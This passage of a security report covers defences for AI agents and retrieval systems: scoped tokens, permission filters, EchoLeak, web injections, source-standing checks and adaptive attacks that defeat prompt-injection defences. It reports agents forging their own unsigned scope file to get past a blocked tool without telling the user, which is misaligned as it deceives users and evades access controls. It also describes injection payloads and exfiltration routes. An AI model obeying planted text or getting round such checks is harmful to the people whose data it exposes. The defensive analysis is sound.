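The formal security goal is weaker than the argument for it implies. It requires every returned row to belong to some hotel in $E(p)$, the set in the formula above. A server that correctly validates `hotel_id` meets this goal even if the field stays. Removing the field protects Omar's other 39 hotels only if something other than the model has limited his session to one. If his token covers all 40, the new tool can return reservations from all of them. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that their goal doesn't confine the agent to the hotel intended for a session, although their experiment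 did confine sessions this way.

### The 373 trials

The experiment consisted of 373 trials with eight models from five providers, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three versions of GPT-5.6. The user was allowed to see data for three hotels and was working on one. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed another hotel's data in any tool result.

In some trials the user made an ordinary-sounding request, saying that they were preparing a comparison and wanted the same figures for a second hotel. The three arms of the experiment gave these results for that request:

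| Arm | Trials | Observed attempts | Served by the tool | Obtained by forging the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model names the hotel and the server validates it | 41 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| B: no hotel field, and the session sets the scope | 56 | 24 | 0 | 12 |
| C: as in A, with a prompt rule against reading other hotels | 33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Arm A, models read the second hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials (63%), and in all 26 trials where they tried to. The 63% depends on which models were tested, since all 15 trials without an attempt came from the GPT-5.6 versions. The server granted every attempt regardless of the model, as expected from its rule of serving any hotel on the user's list.

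Those 26 also may not have been breaches, because the user asked for the second hotel and was entitled to see it. The trials with planted instructions are better evidence that retrieved text can change the identifier. When the instruction was hidden in a guest's note, arm A leaked in 9 of 66 trials. All nine were among Gemini 3.1 Pro's 18 trials.

The same kinds of attack failed in all 108 trials under arms B and C. But those trials used only Claude and the GPT-5.6 versions, which had also resisted every such attack in arm A, so the trials provide little evidence about the defences.

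The prompt rule in arm C looks effective for Claude, which read the second hotel's data in all 18 of its arm A trials with the ordinary request and in none of its 18 trials with the rule. Baig and colleagues found no leaks in 33 trials with the rule and put the upper confidence limit on the leak rate at 10%. The limit would be about 18% for Claude's trials alone. They didn't test the rule on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it was most needed.

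In arm B, the tool rejected every call that named another hotel, but the test software kept each session's scope in an unsigned file that some agents could write to. In 12 of the 56 trials, the agent forged its scope and called the tool again without telling the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 11 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in one. Claude never did, even with the same access to files.

A signed token should prevent this forgery, because the agent can't produce the login service's signature. The production server refused every request that Baig and colleagues sent with missing, expired or altered credentials. A company needs to both remove the hotel field and use a signed token, because removing the field achieves little if the agent can rewrite its own scope.

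### The cost in speed

Taking the scope from a token can slow down the database, because the token may list many hotels. An index lets a database go straight to one hotel's rows, but one common way of comparing each row with the token's list kept the database from using the index and took 5.8 seconds. Turning the list into a small table and looking up each hotel separately was 57 times faster, at 0.1 seconds.

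The production module took 452 milliseconds for a user with three hotels, compared with 65 for a filter on hotel alone. Most of the difference came from a condition that hides deleted records, because the database had no suitable index for it. Between 10 and 15 hotels, the database switched to a different search plan and the time jumped from 1.1 to 10 seconds. At 30 hotels it was 10.8 seconds, so Omar would probably wait about that long for each query. The version enforced inside the database is safer and also faster, taking 1.5 seconds at 20 hotels.

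The production system also opens a new database connection for each request, since a reused one might carry one user's scope into another user's query. This added 638 milliseconds in a test that connected through a VPN. Connecting to a nearby server would take less time.

All these times come from one company's database, which was missing certain indexes. Baig and colleagues didn't compare their design with a competing one on the same data, or measure the total time a user waits. Like any filter, the design also enforces an administrator's mistakes.

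### Narrowing a credential to one task

If Ana's assistant holds a token with her full permissions, it can still misuse anything she is allowed to read. For example, the line in the supplier's offer might tell it to look up other contracts.

A task-limited credential reduces this risk by covering only what the current task needs. When Omar opens the page for one hotel, the application could request a token that allows reading that hotel's reservations for ten minutes, which would reduce the reachable data from 200,000 reservations to 5,000. In an example from FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a purchasing specialist can reach several repositories, but the agent summarising documents in one of them may need only a single dataset. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a vendor's blog post, quotes a May 2026 guide by six national cyber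 agencies that advises organisations to limit access to the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed.

Traditional scopes such as "files:read" are too coarse for this. NIST's August post points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that lets software request more specific permissions. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for passing authorization details along a chain of people and agents so that permissions shrink with each delegation.

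The difficult part is deciding what the task is. In *The role of intent in securing AI agents*, Apelblat proposes activating permissions only when an agent's declared intent and circumstances match limits approved in advance. Apelblat runs a security company, and the article reports no test of the idea. If the model writes the declaration after reading untrusted text, an attacker can influence the declaration just as they can influence a hotel identifier. It is safer to set the limits from the user's own selection before the agent retrieves anything.

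Some tasks need broad access. If Omar asks which of his hotels had the most cancellations, the agent needs data from all 40. A tool that returns one total per hotel would answer the question without giving the agent any guest records. If a task needs more than its token allows, the agent can ask Omar to approve an extension, as with Progent's policies. However, NIST warns that frequent requests cause consent fatigue.

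### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has published principles for agent identity but hasn't finished its practical guide. The work began in February 2026, when its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE asked how organisations identify, authorise and audit agents, and which controls reduce prompt injection. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

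In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), posted on 27 October, sets out ten principles designed for agents, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent is allowed to do should be separate from what it decides to try, which is also the reason for taking the hotel identifier away from the model. The agent's actions should go into a record that it can't alter.

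The project is still at an early stage. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and asks for views on the project's scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.) NIST plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems. It acknowledges that current standards don't fully meet all ten principles, but notes in its August post that companies can already issue tightly scoped tokens that work only at the intended service.

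## Document filtering and API-layer enforcement compared

Once a request carries Ana's identity, a company can check it in a document filter, at the API layer, or in both places. A company without time to build both at once needs to know which failures each one stops.

### Six failures

In this table, the document filter is a permission condition inside the database. The API layer is a server that checks every call but lets the search choose individual chunks.

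| Failure | Document filter | API-layer checks |
|---|---|---|
| The search finds another group's document | Stops it, because the filter tests every chunk | Stop it only if that group has a separate index |
| An administrator has withdrawn the requester's access | Stops it if the labels are up to date | Stop it if the server looks up current permissions for each result |
| A program skips the filter | Still works if the database applies the rule itself | Stop it if the server is the only route to the data |
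| A tool has excessive rights | No effect, because the tool doesn't use the search | Stop calls that the policy doesn't permit |
| Several permitted steps add up to a harmful sequence | No effect, because the filter judges each read separately | Can stop it if the server keeps a record of earlier steps |
| The requester may read a document that contains hostile text | No effect, because the requester has permission | Don't keep the text out, but can block some actions it asks for |

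Document filtering works best against leaks between groups. The severance letter and the buying policy may be in the same index, and an API-layer rule that lets Ana search that index can't allow access to one and block the other.

For the contract that Ana lost access to yesterday, how current the permission record is matters more than where the check happens. The server has an advantage during a long run, though, because an administrator may withdraw access after the assistant has fetched the contract. By then the search filter has already run, but the server can check the contract again before the next model call.

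A file tool has excessive rights if, for example, it logs in as an administrator and can delete any folder. The API layer can refuse a deletion, but giving the tool a narrower account is safer because the limit then applies even when someone reaches the tool without going through the server.

Harmful sequences are harder to stop. Ana's assistant is allowed to read one supplier's offer and to write to the other supplier, who is on the approved list, but if it does both, the first supplier's prices can reach a competitor. To prevent this, the server has to record that the run has read the offer, and the policy needs a rule such as "after reading one supplier's offer, ask Ana before writing to another". Nobody can review every possible sequence, since 30 tools allow 900 ordered pairs and 27,000 ordered triples. Rules about types of data and recipient are more manageable. The record also has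 to cover a long enough period, or the assistant could avoid the rule by reading the offer in one run on Monday and sending the email in another on Tuesday.

Neither approach keeps the supplier's planted line out of the context, because Ana may read the offer and needs it for her comparison.

### The OGX experiment

Arceo and Narsing used GPT-4o-mini to test four arrangements, with the agent's loop running on either the client or the server, and the search either applying a permission filter or not. Each arrangement received 300 permitted queries, 300 probes in which a user asked for another department's material, and 90 probes containing a prompt injection. A simple stand-in for the login service matched each token to a department, so the experiment didn't test errors in identifying the user.

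| Loop | Filter | Department probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Median time | 99th percentile time | Requests per second, 1 at a time | Requests per second, 25 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Off | 100% | 72 of 90 (80.0%) | 3.6 s | 10.8 s | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Client | On | 0% | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s | 9.8 s | 0.5 | 4.2 |
| Server | Off | about 98% | 56 of 90 (62.2%) | 7.5 s | 16.5 s | 0.2 | 2.2 |
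| Server | On | 0% | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s | 14.6 s | 0.2 | 2.6 |

The paper reports rates of 98% to 100% for the two unfiltered arrangements and 100% for the client-side one, so the server-side rate must be about 98%.

Switching on the filter cut the leak rate to zero wherever the loop ran, while moving the loop to the server without a filter prevented almost no leaks. Arceo and Narsing also conclude that the filter removed the leakage. They recommend the server-side loop because a client could skip the filter, but the experiment doesn't measure how often clients do.

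The experiment also tests only part of what an API layer can do. Its server-side loop searched documents, but it included no withdrawn permissions, tools with excessive rights or harmful sequences. The entries for those cases in the table of six failures are based on reasoning about what information is available to each check.

In the injection probes, a user typed the injection into the query, for example by claiming a different role or pretending to debug the system, so the probes don't test instructions hidden in a document. The injections didn't cause the leaks, which Arceo and Narsing attribute to ordinary search by relevance. The injection probes leaked less often than the plain ones, perhaps because the extra wording made the query less similar to the forbidden documents. The filter blocked every injection probe because its decision doesn't depend on the query's wording. This supports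 the claim that injections can't extract another department's documents from the index, but it doesn't show whether an instruction planted in a document can cause misuse of documents that the requester is allowed to read.

Liu and colleagues report that leakage between departments fell from 80% to 0% with OGX. However, the 80% figure matches the rate for injection probes in the unfiltered client-side loop, not the rate for department probes.

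In both loops, the filtered requests were slightly faster than the unfiltered ones. Arceo and Narsing attribute this to varying response times from the outside model service. When they ran a model on their own hardware, filtering by department added 5.5 milliseconds to a search that took 284 milliseconds. The choice of loop affected speed far more than filtering did. Throughput grew only about 8- to 13-fold when the number of simultaneous requests rose 25-fold, although Arceo and Narsing describe the growth as linear.

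### Why another test gave 52%

Arceo and Narsing's test with artificial embeddings had a leak rate of only 52% without a filter because its queries were different. The department probes were designed to retrieve forbidden material, whereas the scores in the artificial test suggest that each query targeted material the user was allowed to access.

Without the filter, the search always returned the wanted chunk in the top five, but it often ranked other departments' chunks higher. The mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first wanted chunk) was 0.700, the score that would result if the wanted chunk came first for 40% of queries and second for the other 60%. With the filter, the wanted chunk always came first.

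The 52% is therefore best understood as the share of ordinary queries that also retrieved another department's text, in a collection where the departments' documents were unusually similar. A real company's rate would depend on what its employees ask and how much its departments' subjects overlap.

### Whether a company has to choose

The main argument for a document filter is that it sits next to the data. A rule attached to the database table applies to every program that queries the index, including any old reporting scripts that no gateway covers. The rule is also short enough for one person to review.

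The argument for enforcing access at the API layer is that a database receives too little information to control an agent. It receives a query and an identity, but nothing about the email the agent will send next. With document filtering, a company with an index, a mail system and a wiki also needs three filters, whereas one API server can apply a common policy to all three and keep a single log.

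However, the server is a large program with wide access. One mistake in its code can expose every department's documents unless the server passes the requester's identity to the database.

These arguments support using both document filtering and API-layer enforcement. A filter and a gateway can enforce the same policy at two different points, and OGX already combines them. A company needs to choose between them only when deciding which to build first.

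An agent that only answers questions from a shared index needs the filter first, because the main danger is that someone receives a document they shouldn't see. Once the agent can send messages, change records or run programs, it needs API-layer checks too. Arceo and Narsing consider their full design unnecessary when a system serves a single tenant, holds only public data or already gives each tenant separate infrastructure.

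Document filtering and API-layer enforcement usually rely on the same login service and the same labels, so a single error can defeat both. If someone has labelled the severance letter as a purchasing document, for example, it passes both checks. Using both therefore gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. In that case, two checks that each missed one forbidden request in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000.

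### EchoLeak

Two incidents in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's work emails, files and chats, are useful test cases for the two approaches. The more serious was EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account from Aim Labs, the research group that discovered the flaw.

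When the employee asked Copilot a question and the search retrieved the email, the email's text instructed the model to put the most sensitive information in the context into a web address. Her browser automatically contacted that address while displaying the answer, which delivered the information to the attacker. She didn't need to open the email or click on anything.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw, which had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said customers didn't need to do anything. Ravia knew of no affected customers and said Microsoft had confirmed there were none.

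A document filter wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the employee was allowed to read both the email in her inbox and the internal files that Copilot retrieved.

A gateway that checks tool calls might not have prevented the leak either. The information left through the displayed answer, so the agent never had to call an email tool. An API layer could stop this only by treating the answer as an outgoing message and removing every address that could carry data outside the company.

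Microsoft already had defences of this kind. A classifier looked for injected instructions, other software removed outside links, and a browser rule limited which sites the page could contact. Aim Labs got past all three. The classifier had to judge language, and it missed the email because the text looked like instructions for a person. The other two defences were exact rules in the right place, but they failed because they didn't cover every route. The link removal didn't recognise every way of writing a link, and the browser rule allowed a Microsoft service that would pass data on to other sites.

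Ravia calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. His comparison with traditional software describes a confused deputy. Willison (2025) says such attacks need three things: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one stops the theft. Copilot needs private data to be useful, so the practical choices were to keep outsiders' emails and internal documents out of the same context, or to block all outgoing routes whenever both were present.

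Aim sold guardrails against such attacks, so it had a reason to emphasise that customers couldn't have protected themselves through their own settings. The claim is still plausible, given that Microsoft fixed the flaw without any action by customers.

### The confidential emails

The second incident involved no attacker. In January 2026, customers discovered that Copilot Chat was summarising emails labelled confidential, according to Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization* (2026). In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. It began releasing a fix on 10 February.

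Microsoft later told Neowin that the bug hadn't given anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see, because users had written the affected emails themselves. It acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded them. The notice also appeared on a support site for staff of England's National Health Service (NHS). According to a report carried by GMX, the NHS said the processed emails stayed with the people who wrote them and that the bug had exposed no patient information.

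These statements are consistent if we read the label as restricting the assistant. An employee may open her own confidential email even if her employer forbids an AI service from processing it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* makes this distinction and calls Microsoft's answer about user access beside the point. That criticism goes a little too far, because it matters whether colleagues or outsiders could read the emails, but Microsoft's answer doesn't excuse the failure to follow the employer's rule.

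An ordinary permission filter would have let every affected email through, because it checks only whether the user may read an email. The search also needed to check whether the assistant may process it. Microsoft had designed Copilot to exclude emails it wasn't allowed to process, but the exclusion didn't work for two folders.

The most useful extra control would have been a second label check where the software assembles the context, applied to every item regardless of its folder. This check would work only if the label stayed attached to the email throughout retrieval and the check didn't reuse the faulty code. A simple test could also have exposed the bug. Testers would put a labelled email in every folder, ask Copilot to summarise each one, and repeat the test after every software update.

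### What an authorized user can still extract

Permission checks control who can use a document, but not how much of it they can extract. This matters to a publisher whose subscribers may ask questions about its books but may not copy them. Liu and colleagues argue that legitimate subscribers pose the greatest extraction risk to licensed collections, yet only 16 of the 118 studies in their survey model an authorized user as the attacker, while 47 consider an outsider who can only send queries and 39 someone who can add documents to the collection. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar emphasis: attacks that plant false or malicious data made up 28.4% of the literature they classified.

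The tests are also usually undemanding. Of the 118 studies, 51 give the attacker one query and 25 allow no interactive queries. Only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adapt each one to the previous answers.

Researchers also define leaks differently. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues confirm that Namboothiri's 86.1% measures retrieved chunks, not leaked answers. The same entry lists rates of 41.3% and 29.5% for answers containing forbidden keywords, which suggests that at least some of the systems measured had no working filter.

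To show how much the choice of measure matters, Liu and colleagues built a test collection of 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. People wrote three questions about facts in each document. Some documents were off limits to the user, while others could be used to answer questions but not quoted. An automated attacker, which never saw the written questions, could send three queries, changing its approach according to what the system released, refused or blanked out.

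One defence was an output guard that removed any run of eight tokens matching a protected document. It ignored superficial changes, such as separators between words, that an attacker might request to disguise a copy. The table gives results for 40 documents that users weren't allowed to quote and that the search had found:

| Defences | Answers with a copied 20-token passage, Qwen3-8B | Hidden facts recovered, Qwen3-8B | Hidden facts recovered, Qwen2.5-3B |
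|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% | 40.8% |
| Output guard | 0.0% | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Output guard and an instruction to summarise | 0.0% | 39.2% | 14.2% |
| Output guard and permission filter | 0.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

The guard stopped all the long copies but protected few of the facts. With Qwen3-8B, the attacker recovered 58 of 120 facts with the guard on and 72 with it off. A fact such as a price or a date is shorter than eight tokens, and the model can also paraphrase it.

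A test with a single query would have missed this. The attacker had recovered only 3.3% of the facts after one query and 5.0% after two, but 48.3% after three, which suggests that the third query was much more effective than the first two.

Some of the recovered facts may have come from the model's training instead of the documents. Models have usually trained on Wikipedia, and with the guard on, the attacker recovered 62.7% of the Wikipedia facts but only 24.4% of those from scientific papers. Training probably doesn't explain most of the result, though. In a related test without the guard, where the attacker had up to seven queries, the attacker recovered 43 percentage points more of the facts from Qwen3-8B when the document was present than when it was missing.

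Human judgements were mixed. In a separate sample rated by people, the guard cut the share of answers revealing a substantial part of the source from 66.7% to 38.9% for Phi-4-14B, and from 33.3% to zero for Qwen3-8B. Each percentage is based on only 18 answers. Liu and colleagues discuss only the Phi-4-14B result in their main text, so the guard looks weaker there than in the full ratings.

Adding the permission filter more than halved the facts recovered from Qwen3-8B, because the attacker couldn't extract anything from a document that never entered the context. The remaining 22.5% would include facts from documents the user was allowed to ask about. Whether recovering those facts counts as a leak depends on the terms of access. When Ana asks about a supplier's offer, the assistant is supposed to give her the facts, but a subscriber who rebuilds a licensed database from answers may be breaking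 the contract.

The filter's benefit also depended on complete labels. When Liu and colleagues removed 12.5% of the labels and let unlabelled documents through, 12.5% of the forbidden documents reached the context. Verbatim copying of these documents rose from zero to between 9.4% and 12.5%, depending on the model. When the filter refused unlabelled documents, none got through. Scores on ordinary questions fell slightly, from a range of 0.25 to 0.37 across the four models to a range of 0.23 to 0.35.

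An API layer can count and limit each user's queries, which a filter on individual searches doesn't do. A limit wouldn't stop someone who wants a few facts, since three questions about one document look like normal use. It would help against bulk copying, because at three queries per document, extracting facts from 10,000 documents takes 30,000 queries, far more than an ordinary subscriber is likely to send.

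## Judging retrieved text by its source and content

After the permission checks remove the severance letter and the old contract, Ana's assistant still has four items: the buying policy, the supplier's offer, the web page on prices and its own note from last week. Ana is allowed to read all four. But the offer contains a line addressed to her assistant, and she doesn't know who wrote the web page. The control layer has to judge how much to rely on each item. It can check where the text came from, examine the text itself, or compare it with other sources.

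### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers looked for phrases common in injections, used the Gemini model to classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. Many of the injections were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants promote a business. Others were instructions for AI systems to stay away from the site or to add useful context to their summaries. Some were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and most looked like experiments by individual site owners.

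The number of malicious pages grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so this could mean a rise from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The increase suggests growing interest, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely its agent is to encounter such a page.

In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on live sites. One gave step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another contained a command to delete what looked like a backup folder. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique, but documents no agent that obeyed any of the ten. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* points out that neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

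The best figures on how common injections are on the web come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl. It confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in every million. These pages belonged to only 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), so one owner can account for many of the injections. For example, Sewani calls hidden text that redirects users to another site one of the most widespread patterns, but Khodayari and colleagues found all 1,262 instances of one such template on a single host.

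In a test where 13 models summarized pages with injections, the models followed the planted instructions in up to 8% of trials when the software had converted the page to plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when it had kept the page's structure. The test used injections that were already on the web and had not been tailored to these models.

All three searches were for known phrases, so they would have missed an injection in new wording. They also covered only public pages, whereas Ana's supplier sent its offer directly to her company. An attacker targeting a particular company has good reason to do the same, so the low rate on the public web is a poor estimate of her risk.

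### Judging the source

The simplest way to judge text by its source is an allow-list, which names the sites or senders whose text the agent may use. For price research, Ana's company might approve a commodity exchange and two trade journals. That list would exclude nearly all the hostile pages in the web studies, but it would also exclude most of the useful ones.

An allow-list lists approved sources, but many sources publish text by people who don't run them. About 81% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from the site's own operator. Another 18% were in job postings, marketplace listings and similar third-party material, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. A company that approves a marketplace because it trusts the operator also approves every seller's product descriptions.

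A company's own index has the same weakness. The personnel folder contains applicants' CVs, the support system contains customers' complaints, and a wiki page may include a supplier's email that a colleague pasted in. The software may label all of them "internal", and the wiki's history will name the colleague as the author. The supplier's offer in Ana's results could also be labelled "internal", because somebody saved it in the purchasing folder.

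The connector that imports a document should record who originally sent it, not only which folder it was in. When a page mixes text from several people, each chunk needs its own record. Copying and pasting usually destroys this information, so software can't always recover it. A cautious default is to treat everything in a place that accepts outsiders' text, such as the support system or the folder of incoming offers, as if an outsider had written it.

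An edit history helps with shared pages because it shows who changed each paragraph and when. If an unfamiliar account changed the buying policy an hour ago, the software can retrieve the last version that a purchasing manager approved. This protection fails if an attacker has stolen the manager's account. Old edits may also be unsafe, since an attacker can plant text and wait.

A digital signature gives stronger evidence of origin. It can prove that the offer came from the supplier and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the supplier's statements are true.

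### Whether the source may make the claim

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied what happens when a genuine source lies about a competitor. They asked agents to choose between two software packages from a public catalogue, where each publisher writes the description of its own package. In the attack, one publisher adds a sentence falsely stating that the other package is no longer maintained. The sentence contains no instruction, and the publisher posts it under its own name.

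One model chose the attacker's package in all 72 test cases. Adding a valid signature to the listing reduced this only to 69, and half the replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Among newer models, GPT-5.5 never picked the attacker's package when the agent had to call an installation tool, but Claude Opus 5 did so in 43 of 72 cases.

Louck and colleagues propose checking standing, which means whether a source is entitled to make a claim about its subject. If $s$ is the speaker, $u$ is the subject of the claim and $p$ is the kind of claim, the claim is admissible when

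$$s=u \quad\text{or}\quad s\in \text{AUTHORITY}(p)$$

A source may describe itself, but it may describe someone else only if the platform has named it as an authority on that kind of claim. Under this rule, a supplier's offer can state the supplier's own delivery time, but the assistant should disregard a claim in it that a competing supplier is about to stop production. The assistant only has to compare the identities of the two companies, which is much easier than finding out whether production is stopping.

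The system treats the publisher listed in the catalogue entry as the speaker. A language model reads the description to find what each claim says and whom it is about, and ordinary software then applies the rule. If a description contains a claim without standing, the software deletes that sentence and the agent chooses again. This stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had worked and changed none of 348 choices between honest listings. The check flagged 6 of 645 honest pairs. On thirteen further models, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, and 10.3% of the attacks still succeeded after the sentence was deleted.

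A gentler remedy is to keep the sentence and tell the model who wrote it. Louck and colleagues tried this by presenting each description as a quotation from its publisher, but the attack still worked in all 72 cases. The model often attributed the claim to the publisher and then relied on it anyway. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the number of successful attacks to 51. The software itself therefore has to act on the source of a claim, because telling the model isn't enough.

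The rule does not stop a supplier from lying about its own goods. Nor does it stop a supplier from suggesting a self-serving standard, such as "choose whoever offers the longest warranty", because this makes no claim about a competitor. It also blocks a true warning about a dangerous product unless the person giving it is listed as an authority. Finally, the rule is harder to apply to office documents, which often lack a reliable record of their author, than to a package catalogue, which records who published each entry.

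The component that locates the offending sentence in a text can also fail. An early version carried out a task that appeared in the text, so Louck and colleagues had to change how they separated the text from the component's own instructions.

### Scanning the text

Many systems scan retrieved text for signs of an injection before the model reads it. The simplest scanners match phrases and produce many false alarms, because security articles quote the phrases attackers use. Of the 27,860 matches Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, only 43% were real injections. The rest included tutorials, source code and news stories.

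A classifier is a model trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It scores each passage, and the software withholds passages that score above a threshold the company chooses. When hostile text is rare, even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. Suppose it catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. If 8 pages in a million are hostile, it would flag about 8 hostile pages and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. A larger share of alarms would be real in an inbox that attackers target, which is a reason to set the threshold separately for each source.

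Some hostile text contains little that a scanner can detect. The EchoLeak email passed Microsoft's classifier because it read like a message to a person, and a false claim about a competitor contains no instruction. Louck and colleagues examined twelve published defences, including ones that check text for instructions, and found none that could distinguish such a claim from ordinary marketing.

Software can also remove the parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the page's code. About 70% of the injections in Khodayari and colleagues' full collection were in such parts. Removing these parts before converting the page to plain text would eliminate most known web injections without the software having to interpret any text. It wouldn't help with the line in Ana's offer if the supplier wrote it in the visible text, and attackers would switch to visible text if the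 practice became common.

### Marking text and training the model

Other defences leave the retrieved text in the context and are meant to make the model treat it as information instead of instructions. Spotlighting, a method from 2024, uses special markers to separate the user's request from retrieved text and tells the model how to treat each part. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the model reads it last. Both methods add little overhead because they only change the text in the context.

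Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by origin. They create examples in which a retrieved document contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, and train the model to follow the request. After enough examples, the model should generally put the developer's instructions first and the user's second, and treat instructions in documents as data. MetaSecAlign is a published model trained this way. The ranking is a learned tendency, so unusual wording can still lead the model to follow an instruction in a document.

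These methods can work well against a fixed set of attacks. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. But the attacks in a fixed set were written before the defence was known, so they are not tailored to get around it.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could change their methods after each failure. An automated attacker writes a candidate text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the text. The researchers also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences by hand.

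The automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Human contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Most of the 12 defences failed over 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some of the 12 protect against users misusing a model rather than against planted text, but the defences for retrieved text did no better as a group.

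The 90% success rate may not apply to real attacks on such a system, because Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power and wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. An outsider usually can't watch Ana's assistant respond to each attempt. But if her company uses a commercial product, the attacker can often buy the same product and practise on it.

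Later tests have found smaller but still large effects. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged over the defences, the strongest fixed attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. MetaSecAlign and two other defences did well against fixed attacks but failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones.

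Larger commercial models are also vulnerable to persistent attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to make models reveal secrets. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all their secrets within 10 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed all three of its secrets. The test measured leaked secrets, so it only imperfectly indicates how often these models would carry out an instruction in a document.

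In the same study, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a program that checked each answer before the user received it succeeded, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. That result probably depends on the secrets being easy to recognise. As Liu and colleagues found with their output guard, a program that catches exact copies can miss a reworded fact.

An injection success rate means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1-0.99^{100}$). Sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. The attacker's chance should be higher than this formula predicts if they learn from failures, and lower if the company notices the first few attempts and blocks the rest.

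Researchers have begun to report such tests more carefully. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the attacker up to 10 rounds and refines the attacks separately for each defence. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a new training method, tried an automated attacker. In most of the configurations tested, the attacker succeeded too rarely to learn anything. The paper does not count this as evidence of safety, because a better attacker might have succeeded.

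Adaptive testing is less advanced for defences that run outside the model and block its actions, such as Progent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test in which the attacker knows the policy and can try to deceive the person who approves exceptions. The paper leaves open whether these defences would keep their low attack success rates against a strong attacker.

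### Poisoned documents

An attacker can also change an agent's answer without giving it any instruction, by adding false documents to the collection it searches. Researchers call this corpus poisoning. According to Mu and colleagues, a poisoned document must be similar enough to the expected question for the search to return it, and convincing enough that the model bases its answer on it rather than on other evidence or its training. For example, someone who wants to mislead buyers about a material's price could publish a page that closely matches the usual question and states a false figure.

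Filters often look for passages that differ from the rest, but attackers can write fluent poisoned text that fits in. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* identifies this as a weakness of current defences. Of the papers it classified, 42 are mainly about attacks that poison a collection in advance, and only 4 are mainly about protecting the collection. The five defences that *DenialRAG* (2026) tested against a single poisoned document are likewise designed for a document already in the collection. Some of them compare passages with what the model learned in training, which won't help with a company's private contracts.

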